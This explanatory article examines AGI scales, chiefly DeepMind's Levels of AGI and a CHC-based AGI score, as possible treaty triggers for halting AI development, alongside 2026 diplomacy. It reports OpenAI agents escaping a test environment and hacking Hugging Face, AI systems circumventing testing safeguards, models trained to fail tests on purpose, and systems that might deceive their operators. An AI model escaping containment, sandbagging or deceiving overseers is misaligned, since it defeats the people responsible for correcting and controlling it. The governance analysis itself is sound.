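# AGI levels and cognitive test scores as triggers for halting AI development

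## Halt criteria and measures of general intelligence

A halt criterion is a condition that the parties to an agreement write down in advance. Once it is met, they must stop a defined AI activity, such as training larger models. The condition might concern the computing power used to train a model, a serious accident, or the model's test results. Since 2023 researchers have also published scales of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. States could in principle agree to stop at a chosen point on any of these scales. The best known are Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023), a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that yields a score from 0 to 100%, and a 2026 framework from Google DeepMind that divides intelligence into separate cognitive abilities.

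### The parts of a halt criterion

A halt criterion needs a measured quantity, a cutoff on that quantity, someone who does the measuring, and a stated consequence. An invented treaty clause might read:

> If the Joint Testing Office finds that a model developed in a party's territory scores 80% or more on the Common Test, that party shall, within 14 days, stop every training run of a larger model until all parties agree in writing to resume.

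The clause sets a cutoff score of 80% on the Common Test, as measured by the Joint Testing Office. The consequence is a stop to larger training runs within 14 days. Negotiators would need a long time to settle the details. They would have to decide whether the Office tests the public version of a model or the strongest internal one, and whether the model may use tools and try a question several times. Engineers call the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and retries, the harness. Negotiators would also have to define "larger" and decide what happens when a party disputes the result.

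A scale of general intelligence provides a quantity to measure and sometimes suggests a cutoff. The agreement itself has to specify who evaluates AI systems and what happens when one reaches the cutoff. That consequence can be much weaker than a halt, such as an inspection or a meeting.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers roughly agree on what AGI means but disagree on most of the details a cutoff would need. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the common definition, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which set out the Levels of AGI, reviews nine earlier definitions. In a 1997 article on military technologies, Mark Gubrud defined AGI by comparing machines with the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers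 to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI given $100,000 could make $1 million within several months. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel's popular definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, but Morris and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. METR adds two purely economic definitions, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%.

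The choice among these definitions would determine whether a halt had already begun. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues placed the same generation of models, including ChatGPT, at the lowest AI level of their scale, "Emerging AGI", because the models fell short of the median skilled adult on most tasks. Competent readers would therefore have disagreed about whether anyone was breaching a treaty that stopped training "once AGI exists". The profit definition has a different fault, because its condition can be met only after a company has sold the system for some time.

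Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that it is hard to say when AGI arrives in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year". In the same article, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls a regulation that fits every definition of AGI "simply impossible", and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. Gopnik's objection matters less for a treaty than for a theory of mind, because two governments could agree to act on a score without agreeing that it measures a single thing called intelligence. Wang's objection is harder to answer, and it gives negotiators a reason to name one definition and one test.

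Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Its nearest equivalent in the Levels of AGI is the top level, where a system outperforms 100% of skilled people. But after a summit in September 2026, the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In American diplomatic texts since then, the term can refer to any AI system, including ones far below human level.

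### Percentiles, reliability and validity

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with. Those people are the human baseline, and changing the baseline changes the percentile. Suppose 1,000 adults take a programming test and only 100 of them can program. A system that beats all 900 non-programmers and 50 of the programmers is at the 95th percentile of the whole group but the 50th percentile of the programmers. If the cutoff is the 90th percentile, the system triggers a halt only if the baseline is the whole group. Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults as the baseline for all but the lowest levels of their scale, so a test of English writing compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

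Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same system agree. Language models seldom give the same answers twice, so their scores vary between runs. Suppose a model's long-run average on the Common Test is 78%, and its scores on single runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. About one run in four will reach the 80% cutoff by luck. If two states each test the model once, their results will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff about 38% of the time, even if both test honestly. If each state instead averages nine independent runs, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and the chance of a false trigger to about 2%. Averaging reduces only random scatter, so if one state's harness allows more retries than the other's, more runs will not remove the resulting gap between their scores.

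Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that exams written for people, such as the SAT and the bar exam, cannot distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do much of a lawyer's work, but the same score from a machine does not support that inference. A model that has memorised the answers will get nearly the same high score every time, so the test is reliable, but a government can learn little from it about what the model can do.

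A cutoff turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision. Models scoring 79.9% and 80.1% may be practically identical, but under the hypothetical clause only the second would halt a national research programme. Measurement errors that would be minor in a scientific paper could therefore cause disputes between governments.

### Five demands on a trigger between rivals

Domestic law can leave a term vague because a court will eventually settle its meaning. Rival states usually have no court that both will obey, and each stands to gain if the other halts development while it continues. Each therefore has a motive to interpret its own results as low and its rival's as high. To bind both states under these conditions, a trigger has to meet five requirements.

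The parties need to specify a halt criterion in advance. If they leave a term undefined, they will settle its meaning only when one party's model is approaching the threshold, which is when that party has the most to lose from a strict reading. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian comment piece, applies this point to the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. It argues that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas Washington and Beijing have no such shared understanding of an AI incident.

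(2) Separate evaluators get the same answer. An American and a Chinese laboratory testing the same model must place it on the same side of the cutoff. If honest tests disagree as often as in the example above, each side will soon suspect the other of cheating, and neither will be able to prove that it tested honestly.

(3) The trigger is met before the danger arrives. This is a problem for any scale that averages over many abilities, since a single ability may be enough to do harm. Morris and colleagues themselves warn of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and METR's briefing notes that severe risks could emerge, to a lesser degree, from systems short of AGI. Progress may also be uneven, since a system that gains the ability to learn new skills could reach the next level much faster than it reached the last. A model can also do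 harm before its release. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. A test held just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

(4) It is hard to game. Developers normally want high scores, so the usual worry is that they will train a model on the test questions. A halt criterion reverses the incentive, because a low score lets development continue. People who write school examinations have little experience with candidates who want to fail. A developer could train a model to fail selected tasks, submit a weaker version, or test the model without the tools it normally uses.

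(5) The other side can check it. Even a test with repeatable results is useless to a rival that cannot access the model or does not know it exists. Checking requires access, which exposes commercial and military secrets.

These demands conflict. If the parties publish the test questions years ahead, everyone knows the rule and anyone can rerun the test, but developers also have years to train their systems to evade it. Keeping the questions secret makes gaming harder, but then the rival can't confirm that they were fair. Validity and agreement among evaluators conflict in a similar way. Morris and colleagues want tests built from tasks that people value in real life, even if that means giving up measures that are easy to automate or quantify. But automatic scoring is one of the surest ways for two evaluators who distrust each other to get the same result.

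### The declaration and the dialogue of 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The declaration (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) asks companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

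That last phrase comes close to a halt criterion but lacks most of the parts. The signatories name no quantity to measure and no cutoff. Nobody has yet designed the institution that would do the evaluating, and the proposed consequence is a meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, and The Straits Times observes that it does not call outright for a slowdown. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The signatories partly address the demands for checking and for resistance to gaming, since they want access for outside evaluators and cite AI systems that have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards".

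The two leading AI powers acted separately a few days later, when Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit on the incident channel and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common testing practices would help separate evaluators reach the same answer, but they would not commit either side to a cutoff.

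Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week and discussed AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that the technology remain under human control. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. When NBC asked what he meant by guardrails on a minimal basis, he answered that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

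The most specific result, according to Bessent, was that the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times mentions a formal session of the dialogue or any capability threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned, and nothing the two governments have announced suggests that they discussed a threshold. The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

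### What the frameworks were for

Researchers wrote the AGI scales to track progress, but the scales are an obvious place to look for a capability threshold if governments come to negotiate one. The full title of the paper by Morris and colleagues refers to "Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI". They hoped that shared definitions would support risk assessments and "clear criteria from policymakers and regulators", and they modelled their levels on the standard levels of driving automation, which had made it easier to discuss policy on self-driving cars. They also asked developers to document how a model's performance varies from task to task, so that policymakers and others could reach a "shared, nuanced understanding" of uneven systems.

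A halt criterion must give a yes or no answer that a reluctant government will accept. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that their scale was far from providing one. They called their placement of existing systems approximate and wrote that unambiguous classification "will require a standardized benchmark of tasks", which they left to future work.

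## How the Levels of AGI framework grades a system

The Levels of AGI framework grades a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues posted the first version of *Levels of AGI* in November 2023. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a position paper, a format for arguing a view rather than reporting an experiment. In a September 2025 revision, they renamed one level but kept their original ratings of existing systems.

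### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the strengths and faults of earlier definitions. They judge a system by its capabilities, regardless of how it works internally. A system can therefore qualify without thinking like a person or being conscious, and scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness. Evaluators from rival states would have to agree only on what the system did.

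Morris and colleagues argue that a system needs both generality and performance to qualify as AGI. They disagree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who relied on breadth. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify.

The framework grades systems on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help, concern a system's own thinking, and Morris and colleagues regard them as prerequisites for generality. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is optional, so a model without a robot body could still reach the top level.

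Morris and colleagues also rate a system's potential rather than its deployment. A system that can do the required tasks to the required standard in a test is at that level, even if its developer never releases it. A halt criterion needs this rule because a company could otherwise stay below the cutoff by keeping its strongest model for its own use.

The last two principles are to prefer tasks that people value in real life (ecological validity) and to mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues intended each stage to have its own benchmarks and list of risks.

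### The grid of performance and generality

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems (2023 examples) | General systems (2023 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
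| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks. By 2023 developers had built narrow systems at every level. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 because it outperforms the world's top scientists at that task.

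A general system's level describes its broad performance, but the system may do much better on some tasks. Morris and colleagues expected that a Level 1 general system might perform some tasks at Level 2, or perhaps Level 3. They rated the best language models of 2023 as Competent (Level 2) at short essays and simple coding but Emerging (Level 1) overall.

"Levels of AGI" gives two ratings to DALL-E 2, an image generator made by OpenAI. It estimates that the system is Expert, because it produces better pictures than most people can draw, but not Exceptional, because it makes errors such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. The paper adds that the system may be only Competent in ordinary use, since most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. It concludes that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment, which is hard to reconcile with its principle of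 rating potential. A state worried about a rival's engineers would want to know the score those engineers could get. The Expert estimate also compares the system with "most people", although the scale calls for a comparison with skilled adults, so even the scale's designers applied its percentiles loosely.

### Ratings since 2023

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a new rating of any system on this scale since 2023. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision still lists AI at Emerging AGI, not Competent AGI.

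Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) come closest to updating the Levels in *From AGI to ASI*. All of them work or have worked at Google DeepMind, and two, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also helped write the Levels. They use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and they write that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This implies that the general systems of 2026 are still at Level 1, Emerging AGI. Yet they also list recent AI achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid motion and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Emerging AGI is therefore a very wide level that includes both the ChatGPT of 2023 and systems that produce new mathematics.

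Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, did not use the levels when he said in February 2026 that AGI was still five to eight years away. According to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he blamed "jagged intelligence" for the delay. A Google DeepMind model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while models of the same kind still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

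Seven months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Legg called such claims premature and stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

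"Minimal AGI" belongs to a different scale, which Legg described in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Minimal AGI is close to Competent AGI but easier to reach, because it is compared with most people rather than with skilled adults. CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like full AGI. A treaty that deferred to the company's judgement would have to specify which of these definitions applied.

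### What the scale leaves open

Evaluators can use the percentiles to grade a system on one task, but to grade a general system they must combine its results on many tasks. Morris and colleagues say they have not worked out how to do this. They ask which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as the metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. They propose no benchmark because they consider these questions too complex for one group of researchers, and they want other organisations and disciplines to help answer them.

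Morris and colleagues say an AGI benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social abilities, creativity and the learning of new skills. Some tasks could come from existing AI tests or from psychology, provided researchers first check whether a psychological test suits a machine. They also want open-ended and interactive tasks that may need human judgement to score.

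Another open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Modern drivers have electronic safety aids, so comparing the car with someone driving without them would be a poor test of whether it is safe enough. The researchers suggest that the answer may differ from task to task.

The rule on tools also affects whether a halt criterion's cutoff stays fixed. If people may use the newest AI, their scores will rise with each generation of models, and a system will have to improve just to keep its percentile. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then using it. To avoid this problem, they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single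 problem with the technology of 2010.

No list can include everything a general system might do. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark", with a procedure for creating and agreeing on new tasks. Regular additions would make it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. But the parties to a treaty would be accepting a test without knowing its future contents, and any addition could move a model across the cutoff. If each party could veto new tasks, a government with a model just below the cutoff could block the ones its model would pass.

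Morris and colleagues also decline to set a pass mark. They write that a system can be assumed to be at a level if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark. A few lines later, they say they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since generally intelligent people also fail at some things. They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to make.

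*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework, presents the Levels as a first step. It states that a lack of empirical grounding still makes it hard for policymakers to govern AI effectively.

### How the pass mark decides the level

Suppose the parties have agreed on a benchmark of 100 tasks. A system does at least as well as an unskilled person on 95 of them. It beats the median skilled adult on 70, the 90th percentile on 55 and the 99th percentile on 20. Its level is the highest one at which it passes the required share of tasks.

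| Pass mark | Emerging (95 tasks passed) | Competent (70) | Expert (55) | Exceptional (20) | Level awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Expert |
| 60% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Competent |
| 90% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Emerging |

The test results are the same in all three rows. If a treaty ordered a halt at Competent AGI, development would stop with a pass mark of 50% or 60% but continue with one of 90%. Morris and colleagues' wording allows both 50%, which is roughly a majority, and 90%, which is a very high percentage.

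The choice of tasks can also change the level. Suppose the parties keep the 60% pass mark but drop 20 of the 30 tasks on which the system falls short of the median skilled adult. The system now beats the 90th percentile on 55 of 80 tasks, or about 69%, and rises from Competent to Expert even though its abilities have not changed.

If learning a new skill is a compulsory task and a system does it worse than the median skilled adult, the system stays at Emerging however many other tasks it passes. A government that wanted to delay a halt could therefore ask for a higher pass mark or more compulsory tasks, and either request would look like a technical preference.

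### Autonomy and extreme risk

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for how much of a task people hand over to an AI system. At Autonomy Level 0, a person works without AI. At Level 1, the system is a tool for small chores, such as translating a sign. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. At Level 3, it collaborates with a person as an equal. At Level 4, the system leads while a person guides it or does parts of the task, and at Level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

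Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but developers and users still choose how much autonomy to allow. A company that built an AGI could still restrict it to the role of a tool. States could therefore agree to limit autonomy, either alongside limits on training or in place of them.

Morris and colleagues thought fully autonomous agents that do what people intend and know when to consult them would probably become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Developers have given systems a good deal of autonomy much sooner. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers still regarded current models as short of Competent AGI, so a halt set at that level would not have prevented the attack.

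The expected risks also change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from human actions, whether accidental or malicious. At Expert AGI, they expect machines to replace workers in more and more industries, although such systems should also make fewer mistakes. They think that existential and other extreme risks are "most likely to emerge" at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to pursue a badly specified goal. They also warn that the first country to build a superintelligence could gain a large military advantage, and that systems might advance through the levels faster than diplomats can respond. These are informed guesses that no experiments have tested, and Morris and colleagues call for a more complete analysis of the risks at each level.

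The benchmark could connect the levels to particular dangers by testing for those dangers directly. Morris and colleagues lean towards including deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, with the tests run in isolation. They suggest matching some tasks to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which grade models by their dangerous capabilities. But if the tasks were public, malicious developers could train models to do well on them, a problem they leave to further research.

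### What a halt at each level would mean

A halt at Emerging AGI would have taken effect in 2023. If states adopted that cutoff now, they would have to stop at once.

Competent AGI is the lowest level that Google DeepMind's researchers think has not yet been reached. Halting development at that level would come before the widespread job losses that Morris and colleagues associate with Expert AGI. States would keep the models they already had but give up most of the benefits of better ones. They might also get little warning, because the scale does not divide Emerging AGI into smaller steps that would show how close a system is to Competent AGI.

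A halt at Expert AGI would let states develop systems as good as the median skilled worker but stop them one level short of where Morris and colleagues expect extreme risks. Whether one level is enough margin depends on how fast systems improve. A halt at Exceptional AGI would leave no margin, because evaluators can rate a system only after someone has trained it. By the time they reported the result, the kind of system the halt was meant to prevent would already exist.

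A halt at superintelligence would come later still, and the parties would first have to agree on a definition. Morris and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every individual person across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large organised groups of experts at virtually everything. A system could meet the first definition well before it met the second. Morris and colleagues add that a superintelligence might have abilities that people lack altogether, such as communicating with animals. Percentiles can't grade those abilities, because there are no human scores to compare against.

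### Who benefits from the burden of proof

Morris and colleagues require much less evidence to conclude that a system is below a level than to conclude that it has reached one. A tester can show that a system is below a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Showing that it has reached the level requires a broad benchmark, plus new tasks that the testers add themselves. If the system passes, they may assume that it has reached the level "for practical purposes", though it might still fail a task nobody has tried.

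This rule is sensible for researchers who want to guard against premature claims of AGI. In a treaty dispute, it would favour the state that denies reaching the cutoff, usually the one that built the model and wants to keep training it. That state could defend itself by showing one ordinary task that its model fails. Its accuser would need extensive access to the model and a long series of passed tasks, which would establish only a presumption that the model had reached the cutoff.

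Failures are also easy to find. A model that succeeded at each ordinary task 99% of the time, independently of the others, would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tasks and a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300. A government that could search through thousands of tasks would almost certainly find a failure, even in a model that did better than most skilled adults.

The rule also conflicts with any pass mark below 100%. If the mark is 90%, a system may fail ten tasks in a hundred and still hold the level, so a single failure doesn't show that it falls short. Morris and colleagues respond that the remaining failures eventually become so specialised or atypical that they no longer matter in practice. Two governments would then argue about whether a failed task was ordinary or atypical. If a model made a mistake in simple arithmetic, its own government would call the failure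 ordinary, while the rival government would call it atypical.

Negotiators could remove much of this advantage by judging a system only by the share of tasks it passes. They would fix the pass mark in advance, draw the tasks at random from an agreed pool, and bar either side from using another example to dispute the result. With a pass mark of 60%, the system in the worked example would count as Competent AGI, even though its government could point to 30 tasks on which it does no better than the median skilled adult.

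## How the Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition produces an AGI score

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks make up general intelligence and how many of them a system must pass. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, proposes an answer to both questions. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains, which it takes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from the results of mental tests. It lists tasks for each domain and awards up to 10 points per domain. A system that passes every task has an AGI score of 100% and counts as an AGI.

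### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose several thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, history, pattern puzzles and number series. Vocabulary and history scores correlate at 0.7, where 1 means two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. Pattern puzzle and number series scores also correlate at 0.7, but scores on either of these tests correlate with vocabulary or history scores at only 0.3. These correlations suggest two underlying abilities, or factors, one for knowledge and one for reasoning.

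The method also estimates how strongly each test reflects its factor, which psychologists call the test's loading. The correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings, so if that correlation is 0.7 and the loadings are equal, each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The correlation between a knowledge test and a puzzle test is the product of their loadings and r, the correlation between the two factors. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests, 0.3 = 0.84 × 0.84 × r, so r is about 0.43. People who know more therefore tend to reason somewhat better. Many psychologists explain such correlations by a higher-level factor, which they call general intelligence, or g.

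CHC theory arranges abilities at three levels. The lowest level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and spatial scanning. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing, and the top level is g, or general intelligence. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have learned. His student John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for a 1993 book and arrived at a similar list, and psychologists later merged his model with Cattell and Horn's.

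Clinical psychologists use tests based on the theory to diagnose learning disabilities and other conditions. They give each test to one person at a time and report a score for each broad ability and an overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues write that almost all the major clinical tests moved towards CHC designs in the late 1990s and 2000s. This history makes the categories attractive for a treaty, because psychologists settled on them before any government had a stake in how an AI system would score.

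### Objections from psychologists

In a 2019 article, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued that independent reanalyses of the leading tests often find fewer broad abilities than the publishers report, and that the general factor accounts for most of what the tests measure reliably. If they are right, a separate score for processing speed adds little to the overall score, and psychologists have weak grounds for basing a diagnosis on the highs and lows in a person's scores. John Wasserman published a second critique, "Deconstructing CHC", in the same issue.

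Critics also object that the merged theory obscures a disagreement about its top level, since Carroll believed in a general factor and Horn did not. Another objection is that factor analysis describes how people differ from one another but does not explain how a mind works. If everyone had an ability to exactly the same degree, it would produce no differences in scores, and factor analysis could not detect it.

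Defenders reply that the broad abilities peak at different ages, which a single general ability could not do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, short-term memory between 25 and 29, and accumulated knowledge between 60 and 70. In 2023 Kevin McGrew, who helped create the merged theory and is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, analysed a major test with three colleagues, using a method that does not assume a general factor. They found the main broad abilities again, and argued that models built around g had led psychologists to underrate the separate scores.

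The dispute over g matters less for machines. People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this need not hold for AI systems. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, earned full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. With gaps that large, an overall score cannot replace the separate ones.

### Ten domains and 100 points

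The table gives the points available for each component and the results of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Components and points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
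| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding what others believe 2, planning 1, adapting to changed rules 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
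| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

The domains do not match CHC theory exactly. The speed domain, for example, combines processing speed, reaction speed and, to a lesser extent, speed of movement, which the theory treats as separate broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also include tasks for which they name no counterpart in the theory, such as not making up answers and speaking in a natural-sounding synthetic voice. A century of research on human test scores therefore supports the scale's broad outline better than its individual tasks.

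That research does not support the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain 10 points because they wanted to favour breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in an AI system. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Planning a sequence of actions earns 1 point, the same as judging simple patterns in music. Equal weight may be fair in a description of human cognition, but a government worried about dangerous AI would care far more about planning.

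The score excludes physical abilities such as movement and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They do award a point for moving a pointer quickly, but the system may use a virtual mouse. The definition also leaves out specialised professional skills and, unlike profit-based definitions, economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

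### How a grader awards points

The definition is a long list of task descriptions with examples, rather than a dataset or an automatic test. A person judges whether a system can do each task. Hendrycks and colleagues say anyone can make these judgements, using the best tests available at the time. For many tasks they name an existing test and a required result, but a result can count in several ways.

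A system can show its knowledge of science by earning a 5, the top mark, on Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology. American secondary-school pupils take these exams for college credit. The grader must also check that the system has not memorised the answers and that it can handle small changes to the questions. One subject earns 1 point and two subjects earn 2. A third adds nothing, because the aim is to find appreciable knowledge of science rather than mastery of all of it.

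Visual reasoning has a stricter rule. A system earns 2 points or none, and to earn them it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as rotating shapes mentally, reading charts and telling the time from clock hands. A system that scored 95% on four of the benchmarks and 79% on the clock-reading benchmark would earn none. Passing all five would not guarantee the points, since Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark as a necessary condition and leave the grader to judge whether the system has mastered the task.

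For induction, the grader uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system takes them once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. In each form, it earns no points below the 50th percentile of a human population, 1 point from the 50th to just below the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th upwards. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points, which could mean 1 point in each form or 2 in one and none in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets of these puzzles private so that developers cannot train on them. Outside evaluators therefore cannot repeat this part of the test exactly without help from Hendrycks's team.

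Other points depend on how a system's output sounds or looks to the grader. A system earns 2 points for natural speech if the grader decides that it does not sound robotic. Speech recognition, by contrast, has numerical limits. To match people, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of words wrong in a standard set of clear recordings and fewer than 12.69% in a harder set. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that graders may reach different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

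The rules on tool use are clearer for some tasks than for others. Graders must switch off internet search when they test common sense, memory and the tendency to invent answers, but they allow it for questions about current affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues ask graders to check for memorised answers but describe no check for systems that fail on purpose.

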